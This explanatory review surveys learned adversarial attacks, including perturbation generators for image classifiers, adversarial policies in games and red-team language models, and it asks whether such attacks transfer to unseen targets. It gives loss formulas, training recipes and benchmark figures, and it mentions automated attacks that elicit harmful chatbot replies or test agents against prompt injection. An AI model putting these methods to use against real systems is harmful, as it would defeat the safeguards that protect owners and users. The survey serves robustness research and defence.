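# Adapting learned adversarial attacks to the data and systems they will meet

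## What a learned attack is and why its training data matters

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail by choosing its inputs. The most studied targets are image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. Changing the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice can make the classifier label it wrongly. The changed photograph is called an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term similarly, as a sample close to the original, by some measure of distance, that alters the model's prediction to suit the attacker.

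An attack can itself be a trained model. The attacker trains a network once, then uses it to produce adversarial inputs on demand instead of working out each change from scratch. The network depends on the data and systems used to train it, so it may fail when used on different ones. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and what, if anything, an attacker must do to prevent it.

### One calculation per image, or one model for all of them

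If an attack could change an image without limit, it could fool a bird classifier by pasting a car over the bird. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attack may make. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the usual rule is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no colour value in any pixel may change by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) allowed a change of 10, about 4% of the range. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 16, so success figures from the two are not directly comparable.

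The standard way to find x′ is to solve an optimisation problem for that one image. The attacker looks for the x′ inside the budget that maximises the classifier's loss, the number that training normally reduces. In practice, the attacker computes the gradient (how the loss responds to each pixel), changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the loss, clips the result back inside the budget, and repeats.

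Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, and attackers often lack that access to the model they are attacking, called the victim model. They then compute the change on a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope that it also fools the victim, but often it doesn't. When Wang and colleagues ran a basic iterative attack on ResNet-50, a common image network, the resulting images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, the older network VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, whose design is quite different, 7.5% of the time.

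In a trained attack, the attacker optimises the weights of a network that maps any x to an x′, rather than optimising each x′ separately. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call the trained approach generation-based and the per-image approach optimisation-based. The heavy computation happens in training, and afterwards each image takes one pass through the network. However, the weights can only encode what worked on the training images against the training models. A per-image attack is calculated on the actual image being attacked, though it also depends on old training data through its surrogate model.

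A trained attack can be reused and still be strong. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. They then tested it on a bird classifier, covering 200 species, that had played no part in the training. The generator cut the classifier's accuracy from 87.35% to 32.74%, while the best of four per-image attacks, computed on the same surrogate with 100 steps per image, cut it to 62.27%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a generator, because the methods also differ in what they optimise. This attack model will be the example in what follows.

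### Three kinds of attack model

In the bird example, the image generator is a network that takes a photograph and outputs another of the same size, which a final step clips into the budget. Training runs both the original and the altered photograph through the frozen surrogate and adjusts the generator to make the surrogate's internal features for the two as dissimilar as possible. Zhang and colleagues chose features from a middle layer because middle layers tend to respond to textures and shapes that many image tasks share, while the last layer is tied to ImageNet's own 1,000 classes.

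A policy is the part of an agent that turns observations into actions, and an adversarial policy attacks another agent through the actions it takes. In many settings, an attacker cannot directly change what another agent observes. For example, a pedestrian can step into the road but cannot edit the pixels in a car's camera. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained policies against fixed victims in simulated robot contests. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It had trained for less than 3% as long as the victim. It won because seeing its contorted body disrupted the runner's behavior. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. Other work does perturb an agent's observations, which is more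 like what the image generator does, and *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the two approaches as separate branches of research.

A red-team model is a language model that writes inputs meant to expose failures in another language model. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic loop, in which the red-team model writes a test question, the victim model answers, and a classifier scores the answer for harm. Half a million questions from an untrained red-team model drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which here rewards the model for each harmful reply it elicits, raised that to over 40%. But 78% of the questions from that run contained the word "invisible". Training had settled on one pattern that worked against one chatbot and might not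 work against another.

Most of the people who build attack models are defenders. Perez and colleagues wanted to find failures before users did, and to find more of them than human testers could with handwritten tests. Gleave and colleagues suggest using adversarial policies to uncover failures that ordinary opponents never provoke, and training against those policies. Developers already do something similar with language models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop in which the company trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, then trains its browsing agent to resist the attacks it finds. Mismatch matters especially to defenders because when an attack model fails on a new system, the system may be robust, or the attack model may just be poorly suited to it.

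### Counting successes

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under attack. The attack success rate is a broader measure, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular class, which is harder.

Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. A survey by Gu and colleagues defines the fooling rate both as the percentage of images that the victim misclassifies and as the percentage of adversarial examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. If an attacker alters 1,000 images, 600 of them fool the surrogate, and 480 of those 600 and no others fool the victim, the rate is 48% by the first definition and 80% by the second. The second rate is hard to define in the bird example, because an ImageNet surrogate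 has no correct label for most of the 200 species.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting accuracy after the attack. An accuracy of 32.74% means that 67.26% of the birds were mislabeled. Before the attack, 12.65% were already mislabeled, so the attack lowered accuracy by about 55 points.

Attacks on language models also require a judge to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and the judge is usually another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which is meaningful only once someone has fixed the criteria for success, the distribution of goals the attacker pursues, and the conditions, such as how much access the attacker has. If two studies fix these differently, a 65% success rate in one does not show that its method is better than a method that scores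 40% in the other. Likewise, an attack model's success rate in training is an estimate for the training setting, and applying it to a new setting needs separate justification.

### What can shift

The source distribution is the distribution of the data the attack model trains on, and the target distribution is the distribution of the data it is used on. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. Discrepancy measures quantify how far apart two distributions are, but very different kinds of shift can produce the same value.

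The inputs can differ from the training data in size, brightness and contrast. Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels and bird photographs at 448 by 448. They found that pixel values spread about twice as widely in ImageNet as in a collection of house-number images. When they fed a bird photograph to a network trained on ImageNet, some of its internal feature maps picked out the bird, but others were badly wrong.

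The set of classes can shift, here from 1,000 everyday categories to 200 species. This is separate from a change in the inputs, since two tasks can label the same picture differently. The shift may matter little for an untargeted attack, but it matters for a targeted one because the species the attacker wants as the output may not be among the source classes. According to *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), attacks across domains had only been possible in untargeted form before its method.

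Class balance can change even when the kind of image and the list of classes do not. The bird test set has about 29 photographs per species on average, whereas a camera at a garden feeder would photograph the same few species all day. An attack that fools the classifier on 90% of sparrows and 30% of owls would have a fooling rate of 60% on an even mix of the two, but only 36% if nine birds in ten were owls.

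An attack's success also depends on the victim model. Zhang and colleagues tested the same generator on the same bird images with classifiers built on three different networks. The classifiers' accuracy was within one percentage point of each other before the attack, and 32.74%, 52.99% and 58.04% after it. Victim models also change when their owners repair them. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90% of the strongest attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's in-house attack model, worked on an older GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red.

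Agents can face kinds of shift that a classifier doesn't. Suppose a camera drone uses the bird classifier to see. The dynamics could change (a heavier drone, more wind), or the available actions (a new zoom control), or the reward, if the owner starts rewarding an accurate count of the flock instead of close-ups. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, Pan, Cao and colleagues varied these one at a time for two simulated walking robots, along with the learning algorithm and the network structure. They trained an attack network on several variants and tested it on one they had held out. The attacks transferred relatively easily across changes in dynamics, actions and network structure, and least easily across changes in reward. That makes sense, since a new reward amounts to a new task and the victim may behave quite differently.

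Gleave and colleagues point out that once the victim's policy is fixed, the two-player game becomes a one-player problem for the adversarial policy, with the victim's reactions as part of the environment. Replacing the victim therefore changes the dynamics the attacker faces.

Red-team models that attack with text face similar problems. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) gave their model a written goal, such as eliciting malicious code, and held some goals back for testing. They also trained against one victim and tested on another. A language model with a written rubric judged success in training, while purpose-built detectors judged it on the unseen goals.

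### What the attacker knows

How much a shift matters depends on whether the attacker can anticipate it. In what NIST calls the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the bird classifier, including its weights and training data, and needs no surrogate. Few real attackers have this much access, but NIST explains that testers study the case to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary.

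An attacker who can only query the classifier sends it photographs and sees what it returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks, distinguishes three levels of feedback: the predicted species alone, scores for the few most likely species, or scores for all 200. Each query takes time or money, and a long run of odd-looking bird pictures may alert the classifier's owner.

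Another attacker has no access to the classifier but has some unlabelled bird photographs, and so knows roughly what the target distribution looks like. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, 2020) studied a similar case, in which the attacker makes no queries and has only tens of examples from the victim's problem domain. The resulting attacks still cut the average accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service to 15.40%.

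The least informed attacker knows almost nothing about the target. Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who trains without bird photographs or a bird classifier and makes no queries. The attacker still has ImageNet and the many free models trained on it, and the generator receives the bird photograph it is to alter at the time of the attack. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) assumes an attacker who can query the victim and has as few as 1,000 auxiliary samples, whose features and labels may both differ substantially from the victim's. Suya and colleagues found little work on attackers with plenty of data that only loosely resembles the target's, though they thought this might be the most realistic case.

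### Three views

Some researchers think one attack model can work on targets its maker has never seen, because different models rely on similar low-level features. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) reported success rates of about 88% for generators trained on chest X-rays and 72% for those trained on comics, with no knowledge of the target's data or labels. *NAT* (2025) reported that a generator cut average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 90.81% to 40.94% without training on the victims' data.

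Others hold that an attack model is unlikely to do well without data or feedback from its target. They favour either training a generator on surrogate models and then fine-tuning it with queries to the target, as Suya and colleagues describe, or letting a red-team model learn from the target's replies.

A more sceptical view is that mismatch makes an attack's success hard to predict at all. Suya and colleagues note that removing the overlap between the attacker's data and the victim's can seriously weaken an attack. Sceptics add that a good result on one pairing of source and target is a poor guide to the result on another.

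## The view that one attack can work on unseen targets

The argument for a single attack model is that different image networks rely on some of the same textures and shapes. If a bird classifier and a car classifier both rely on stripes, for example, then adding faint false stripes to a picture should mislead both, and an attacker can learn to add them without any bird images. Training once on any available images would then be enough, and the attacker would not need to collect target data or send queries.

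There is some direct evidence that different classifiers share features. Zhang and colleagues gave a photograph of a car to VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, and averaged the feature maps in one of its middle layers. The average highlighted the car and looked much like the average from a car classifier with a different architecture. But this similarity doesn't show that an attack would work on both. The view depends on whether trained generators can fool classifiers that weren't used to train them.

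### Training against a frozen classifier

Most later work follows a pattern from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, one network makes images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Naseer and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a classifier that somebody had already trained, and froze its weights, so that only the generator learns. One step of training goes like this:

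1. Take a batch of images x. They can be paintings, comics or X-rays, and they need no labels.
2. Pass them through the generator G, which outputs pictures of the same size with no limit on how far they differ from x.
3. Project each output back into the budget: x′ = clip(min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε))). With ε = 10, a pixel that started at 120 and came out of the generator at 200 ends up at 130, while one that came out at 125 stays at 125. The outer clip keeps every value in the valid range.
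4. Run x and x′ through the frozen classifier D and compute a loss from its scores.
5. Send the gradient back through D and adjust the weights of G so that the loss rises.

The obvious loss is plain cross-entropy, CrossEntropy(D(x′), y), where y is the class of the clean image (the classifier's own prediction will do). Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y, so it rises as that probability falls. Naseer and colleagues objected that this loss ignores how the classifier responded to the clean image. Their relativistic loss subtracts that response first:

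CrossEntropy(D(x′) − D(x), y)

Suppose a classifier with three classes scores a clean image 10, 2 and 2, and the first class is correct. Early in training, the altered image gets nearly the same scores, which give the correct class a probability of 0.9993. The gradient of plain cross-entropy on that class's score is then 0.9993 − 1, or about −0.0007, so the generator gets almost no training signal. The relativistic loss uses the differences between the two sets of scores, which are all close to 0. Each class then has a probability of about one third, and the gradient is about −0.67, roughly a thousand times larger.

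The gradient of plain cross-entropy with respect to the score of class i is p′ᵢ − [i = y], where p′ᵢ is the probability of class i for the altered image and [i = y] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The relativistic gradient is rᵢ − [i = y], where rᵢ is the probability of class i computed from the score differences.

Larger gradients probably aren't the whole explanation. Adam, the training algorithm the researchers used, scales its steps to the typical size of the gradients, which cancels much of any overall difference in gradient size. The researchers also hypothesize that a generator trained on the contrast between two responses learns a signal that doesn't depend on the kind of image.

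Naseer and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings against ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, and tested them on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The fooling rate on VGG-16 was 79.2% with plain cross-entropy and 87.0% with the relativistic loss, and three other target networks showed gains of 7 to 9 points. In a separate check, the researchers split ImageNet's classes into two halves of 500 and trained networks from scratch on each half. The relativistic loss again improved transfer, this time to classes the attack had not encountered.

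### New images, or a new classifier as well?

The headline result from this work is a success rate of about 99% for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images and then used on ImageNet photographs. This figure comes from the easier of the paper's two quite different experiments, and can be mistaken for success against an unseen target.

In that experiment, a generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 itself on 99.6% of photographs at ε = 10, and the closely related VGG-19 on 99.0%. Comics did slightly better than paintings, and both did about as well as ImageNet's own photographs. Surprisingly, an attacker can do without images from the target distribution, at least when a surrogate trained on that distribution is available. VGG-16 had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs as VGG-19, so the generator still received information about the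 target distribution through VGG-16's responses.

Even then, changing the victim shifted the results by up to fifty points, while changing the training images shifted them by about ten at most. The generator trained on paintings fooled VGG-19 99.0% of the time but ResNet-152 47.9% of the time. On ResNet-152, the comics generator reached 58.2% and the ImageNet one 52.6%. In the other direction, from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, a generator trained on paintings reached the 87.0% given above.

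The best evidence for the view in 2019 came from tests with a larger perturbation limit, ε = 16. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the generator trained on paintings fooled three other ordinary ImageNet networks 98.9% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 59% to 75% for the best per-image attack in the comparison. It fooled three networks hardened by training on adversarial examples 65% to 75% of the time.

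Longer training made generators stronger against ordinary networks but weaker against hardened ones, so the researchers stopped training early when the target was hardened. They also blurred the generator's output slightly, which helped against hardened networks but hurt against ordinary ones. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can't make these choices.

The harder experiment replaced the surrogate too. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against CheXNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and tested them on ImageNet classifiers. This is cross-domain transfer in the full sense: success against a victim trained for a different task on different data, with no adaptation. Since any disturbance flips some predictions, they compared the results with random noise of the same size. These are the fooling rates at ε = 10:

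| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

When the images and the surrogate both came from radiology, the attack beat noise by 17 points on VGG-19 and by about 4 on the other two networks. The DenseNet-121 victim was the hardest of the three to fool, even though the surrogate, CheXNet, has the same architecture. Sharing an architecture helped little when the two networks had learned from different data.

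The success rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion come from this harder experiment, but at ε = 32, which allows changes of up to about an eighth of the colour range. At that ε, noise alone fooled VGG-19 61.1% of the time. The 88% also applies only to VGG-19. The X-ray generator reached 62.2% on ResNet-50 and 59.5% on DenseNet-121.

Supporters of the view can fairly reply that chest X-rays are a very poor source for learning an attack, because they have little of the texture that ImageNet classifiers rely on and there were only about 10,000 of them. An attack learned from them still beats noise on photographs of animals and everyday objects. This suggests some common weakness, but not one large enough for an attacker to skip adapting the attack.

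### Attacking the middle layers

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who can choose any source dataset should choose a large and varied one, so they trained their generator, the one in the bird example, on ImageNet. They also replaced the relativistic loss, which depends on the surrogate's final scores, with one that compares middle-layer features.

To write that loss down, let f_L(x) be the output of the surrogate's layer L for image x (in VGG-16, the third pooling layer). Training looks for the generator weights θ that minimise

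cos(f_L(x′), f_L(x))

where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). The value is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. No class appears anywhere in the formula, so the attack needs no labels and has no particular wrong answer in view. It just tries to make the picture unrecognisable halfway through the network.

Two additions deal with the differences between source and target. Random normalisation addresses the data. During training, both the clean and the altered image pass through

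RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′)/σ′ + μ

before they reach the surrogate. Here μ and σ are the usual mean and standard deviation of ImageNet pixels, about 0.45 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while μ′ and σ′ are random draws centred on 0.50 and 0.75. Image networks normally begin by subtracting μ and dividing by σ. Applying that to RN(x) leaves (x − μ′)/σ′, so in effect each image enters the surrogate under the statistics of some other, imaginary dataset. Because 0.75 is more than three times 0.23, images arrive with less than a third of their usual contrast. Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping and cropping, helped less because it barely changes the distribution of pixel values.

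The other addition addresses the surrogate, some of whose feature maps respond badly to unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues average all C maps in the layer,

A = |Σᵢ f_L(x)ᵢ| / C

and use the result as a weight on every position, so that the loss becomes cos(A ⊙ f_L(x′), A ⊙ f_L(x)), where ⊙ means multiplication element by element. A few badly wrong maps have little influence on an average over hundreds, and the generator concentrates on the places that most maps agree matter. The researchers call this domain-agnostic attention.

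The tests covered two groups of tasks at ε = 10. The coarse-grained group had four datasets with broad classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the victims' average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 59.9% under the plain cosine loss, and to 57.3% with random normalisation. A generator with the relativistic loss reduced it to 66.0%.

Results varied widely around the average. The version with random normalisation cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 20.8%, but on house numbers only from 96.0% to 88.0%. A digit classifier may make little use of the textures and object parts that models learn from ImageNet, in which case it wouldn't share the weakness the attack exploits.

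The fine-grained group covered birds, car models and aircraft types, with three victim networks for each. Averaged over four surrogates, the plain attack cut accuracy from 90.9% to 46.5%. Random normalisation lowered it to 39.3% and the attention weights to 36.4%. These were large improvements in 2022. The best earlier method compared, a per-image attack, left accuracy 25.9 points higher than the attention version did.

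The attack did more damage to classifiers of bird species than to CIFAR-10 classifiers, even though fine distinctions between species might seem further from ImageNet than CIFAR-10's ten broad classes. One possible reason is that people usually build fine-grained classifiers by taking a network already trained on ImageNet and retraining it on birds or cars. The victim then keeps many of the features it learned from ImageNet, which would make it more similar to the surrogate than "different task" implies.

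These results also show that the best attack depends on the target task. The fine-grained average after the plain attack was 29.2% with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate and 58.7% with VGG-19. On the coarse-grained tasks the order reversed, and DenseNet-169 was the weakest surrogate of the four. Adding random normalisation was more effective on coarse-grained tasks and adding attention was more effective on fine-grained ones, while using both together sometimes did worse than using one alone. Each generator works without adaptation, but Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the target, and such an attacker would have no way to tell which generator to use.

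### From frequencies to single neurons

Later work kept the middle-layer loss and looked for better ways to isolate what different kinds of images share. In *FACL-Attack*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) looked for this shared content in image frequencies, using the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. Following earlier research on making classifiers generalise, they assumed that the middle frequencies carry the shared content, while the lowest and highest carry content specific to one dataset.

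The method uses this assumption twice. Before an image reaches the generator, a randomising step computes

T(x) = φ⁻¹(φ(x + ξ) ⊙ M)

where φ is the transform, φ⁻¹ its inverse, ξ random noise, and M a mask that multiplies low and high frequencies by random factors near 1 and leaves the middle band as it is. Then, alongside the cosine loss, training minimises

cos(z_m, z′_m) − cos(z_lh, z′_lh)

Here z_m and z′_m are the surrogate's features for the middle band of the clean and altered image, and z_lh and z′_lh are its features for everything else. The generator is trained to push the middle-band features apart while keeping the rest close together, so it uses its perturbation budget on the part that should transfer.

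On the same nine fine-grained victims, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, average accuracy after the attack was 51.1% with the plain cosine loss and 44.1% with both components added. Each component alone produced most of that reduction, with randomising giving 46.2% and the contrast between bands 45.4%. The advantage over the plain loss remained when the boundaries between the bands were varied, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

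Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, then added text to the generator's training. They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to place images and text in a common space. In that space, a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfinch" is close to photographs, sketches and paintings of goldfinches. The researchers reasoned that a generator trained to push images away from the phrase should learn an attack that doesn't depend on the images' style.

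Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers learn a few artificial context words, which are vectors with no dictionary meaning, that make CLIP's text features as useful as possible for recognising ImageNet classes. In the second, they freeze CLIP and train the generator on the cosine loss plus

‖φ′ − τ′‖² + max(0, α − ‖φ′ − τ‖)²

where φ′ now stands for CLIP's features of the altered image, τ for the text features of its true class, and τ′ for those of a wrong class, namely the least similar of 16 drawn at random. The first part pulls the altered image towards the wrong description. The second pushes it away from the right one until the distance reaches a margin α. Compared with GAMA, an earlier generator attack that also used CLIP, the new loss gained 1.87 points, and the loss together with the learned context words gained 4.65.

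The approach is sensible, but it stretches the meaning of "unseen". CLIP's training set of 400 million captioned web images very likely includes many birds, cars and aircraft. The attacker hasn't looked at the target's data, but one of the models used to train the generator was probably trained on many similar images. This doesn't matter to a practical attacker, since anyone can download CLIP, but it makes the results weaker evidence that networks trained on different data share weaknesses.

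The research behind *NAT* began with a fault in earlier generators, which tend to draw nearly the same pattern on every image when they attack a whole middle layer. To find out why, the researchers examined LTP, a 2021 attack that increases the squared distance between clean and altered features. They measured how much each neuron (meaning one channel, or feature map) changed in the attacked layer of VGG-16. One neuron changed a great deal, a handful changed moderately, and about 424 of the 512 hardly changed. The most affected neurons all responded to circular textures and the generator drew circles, so the attack depends on the target model also being sensitive to circles.

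*NAT* trains a separate generator for each neuron. If f_Lʲ(x) is the map of neuron j in layer L, generator number j maximises

‖f_Lʲ(x) − f_Lʲ(x′)‖²

and ignores the other 511. Training 512 generators in full would be expensive, so each got about 15 minutes on 3% of ImageNet. The researchers ranked them by how well they fooled a held-out network, DenseNet-121, and fully trained the best 40.

With one try per image, the top-ranked generator reduced the average accuracy of the nine fine-grained victim models to 40.9%, compared with 50.1% to 70.7% for the four earlier methods in the main comparison. Accuracy fell to 18.0% with ten tries and 12.4% with forty. The generators never learn from the victims' outputs, so repeated tries still count as attacking without adaptation.

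Repetition alone raises the forty-try figure, because the attack succeeds on an image if any one of the forty altered versions fools the victim. If each try had an independent 20% chance, ten tries would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Real tries on one image are far from independent, and the steep fall shows that the generators find different weaknesses. But the earlier methods had only one try each, and an attacker must be able to submit the same picture repeatedly.

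The single-try results are easier to compare, because these papers used the same three datasets, the same three types of victim network, the same surrogate (VGG-16) and the same budget (ε = 10):

| Attack | Year | Average victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.85% |
| Relativistic loss | 2019 | 70.67% |
| Cosine loss on a middle layer | 2022 | 51.07% |
| Cosine loss with random normalisation | 2022 | 43.17% |
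| Cosine loss with attention weights | 2022 | 40.65% |
| Frequency-based training | 2024 | 44.05% |
| One generator per neuron, one try | 2025 | 40.94% |
| One generator per neuron, forty tries | 2025 | 12.38% |

The papers from 2024 and 2025 measured their progress against the plain cosine loss, which gave about 51%, although Zhang and colleagues had already reported 40.65% for their attention version. On this test, three years of work on the single-try attack brought no visible improvement over the best 2022 variant. The progress came from having many different generators to try.

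The strongest form of the view, that one attack works on everything, fits poorly with the results in *NAT*. In its tests on 41 ImageNet networks, no single generator was best against all of them. With one try, the average fooling rate was 84.0% on 16 convolutional networks (the surrogate's own family), 53.6% on 18 hybrid designs and 25.0% on 7 transformers. All three rates were higher than those of earlier methods, the best of which reached 18.9% on transformers. With forty tries, the rate on transformers rose to 53.5%.

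The researchers note that the cross-domain result is limited because all the fine-grained victims derive from one family, the ResNets. Ranking the generators with ResNet-152 instead of DenseNet-121 lowered victim accuracy after forty tries by about four points. Using a held-out network related to the victims therefore led to better generators being chosen, but it again relies on a little knowledge about the target.

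### Under common settings

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests two of these generator attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet images and ε = 16. The generator from Naseer and colleagues averaged a 69.6% success rate over eight ordinary networks and five defences. LTP averaged 75.1%, the highest of the seven generator methods compared.

| Victim | Generator with relativistic loss | LTP |
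|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | 95.9–99.2% | 98.4–99.8% |
| ViT (transformer) | 38.3% | 53.5% |
| PiT (transformer) | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 68.7% | 94.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| Randomized smoothing | 31.3% | 29.4% |
| DiffPure | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The success rates reported in 2019 remain near-perfect on convolutional networks but drop on several of the transformers. Of the five defences, HGD and NRP, which try to filter the perturbation out of the image, failed against both generators about 70% to 97% of the time. The three defences in the table kept the success rate to about 42% or less. They are randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, DiffPure, which first cleans the image with a diffusion model, and an adversarially trained network. Against the adversarially trained network, the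 generators succeeded 41% and 42% of the time, barely more than the 39.7% scored by a basic iterative attack that transfers poorly nearly everywhere else.

Test settings alone can change an attack's measured success rate. In *NAT*'s tests, at ε = 10 and with VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTP fooled a standard vision transformer 11.7% of the time. The benchmark's figure for LTP on a vision transformer is more than four times as high. Wang and colleagues also note that recent versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones, and they advise testers to use the recent versions. Scores against older weights may overstate how well an attack works.

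In 2019, Naseer and colleagues could argue from raw success rates that trained generators, which are reusable, were also stronger than per-image attacks. Success rates no longer support that claim, though generators are still faster. OPS, a per-image method that combines image transformations with random perturbations, averaged 91.2% in the same benchmark with ResNet-50 as its surrogate, including 90.6% on ViT and 88.9% on DiffPure. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing across categories like this, since the techniques can be combined and many recent attacks use much more computation on each image.

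Targeted attacks remain much harder to reuse. The best generator in the benchmark's targeted test, M3D, trains against two surrogates at once to reduce the largest disagreement between them. Its success rate averaged 46.8%, but was between 0.2% and 3.5% against four of the five defences. An extension of the Naseer method to targeted attacks averaged 29.9%.

The benchmark attacks only ImageNet classifiers, so it measures transfer between networks that learned the same task. Wang and colleagues accept that the 2019 work confirmed a shared adversarial space across domains, but they call cross-domain transfer the most challenging setting because both the task and the meaning of the images change. The benchmark's comparison of generators omits Zhang and colleagues' attack and the frequency-based, prompt-driven and neuron-based methods. For those methods, the main published evidence of cross-domain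 transfer still comes from tests on bird, car and aircraft classifiers. In those tests, a generator trained only on ImageNet can make a good classifier wrong more often than right, whereas the house-number classifier, attacked in much the same way, lost only eight points of accuracy.

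## The view that an attack must be adapted with target data or feedback

The attack generator trained on ImageNet that makes a bird classifier fail has little effect on a house-number classifier, and an attacker who makes no queries can't tell whether the attack has worked. Researchers who favour adaptation consider this normal.

Proponents of this view argue that an attack model picks up the peculiarities of its surrogate and source images, because it is trained only on the surrogate's outputs for those images. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) attribute what they call "surrogate biases" to differences in architecture, training images and class labels between surrogate and victim. They argue that if these differences are large enough, what the attacker carries over can misdirect the search for a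 perturbation.

A little information from the target might correct much of the mismatch between a learned attack and the system it meets. An attacker who doesn't know which of four generators suits a bird classifier could try each on twenty bird photographs, using eighty queries. Targeted attacks need this information more, because the boundaries around the class the attacker wants differ between classifiers.

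### Images of the wanted class

The easiest information to obtain is a set of sample images. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, gave their generator about 1,300 real photographs of the class they wanted victim models to output, such as fire engines. The generator has the same design as in the 2019 work on the relativistic loss and is also trained against a frozen surrogate. It is trained to make altered images produce the same overall response from the surrogate as real fire engines do, whereas earlier targeted generators were trained to produce a high score on the surrogate's fire-engine output.

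In each training batch, let pᵢ be the surrogate's output for the i-th altered image, rescaled into positive numbers that sum to 1, and let qᵢ be the same for the i-th fire-engine photograph. The first part of the loss is

L = KL(P′‖Q) + KL(Q‖P′), with KL(P′‖Q) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two outputs are identical and grows as they become more different. Its value depends on the direction of comparison, so the loss adds the values for both directions. Images are paired at random within each batch, so over many batches an altered image's output has to match those of fire engines in general rather than that of one photograph.

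The second part, L_aug, repeats the calculation on rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the source images, to favour patterns that survive such changes. The third part, L_sim, computes the cosine similarity between every altered image and every altered copy in the batch, and between every pair of real fire engines. It turns each row of the two resulting tables into probabilities and applies the two-way KL divergence to the result. This should make altered images resemble one another in roughly the way fire engines do. The generator minimises L + L_aug + L_sim.

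At ε = 16, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack produced the attacker's chosen class on 78% to 82% of attempts against four other ImageNet networks, averaged over ten chosen classes. The relativistic generator succeeded on 65% to 74%. With VGG-19, a poorer surrogate, the rates were 27% to 46% for the attack and 6% to 16% for the relativistic generator. The choice of training images made little difference, as a generator trained on paintings scored at most about five points lower than the one trained on photographs, and sometimes higher.

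This comparison doesn't show how much the 1,300 photographs contributed, because the loss changed too and the surrogate already had a fire-engine class. A better test used MoCo, a network trained on images without labels. MoCo has no fire-engine output, so the photographs had to supply the class, and the attack still beat older generators that relied on a labelled surrogate. But the photographs came from ImageNet's training set, which the victims had also trained on. An attacker who photographed fire engines in the street would face a further shift in the data, which the experiment doesn't measure.

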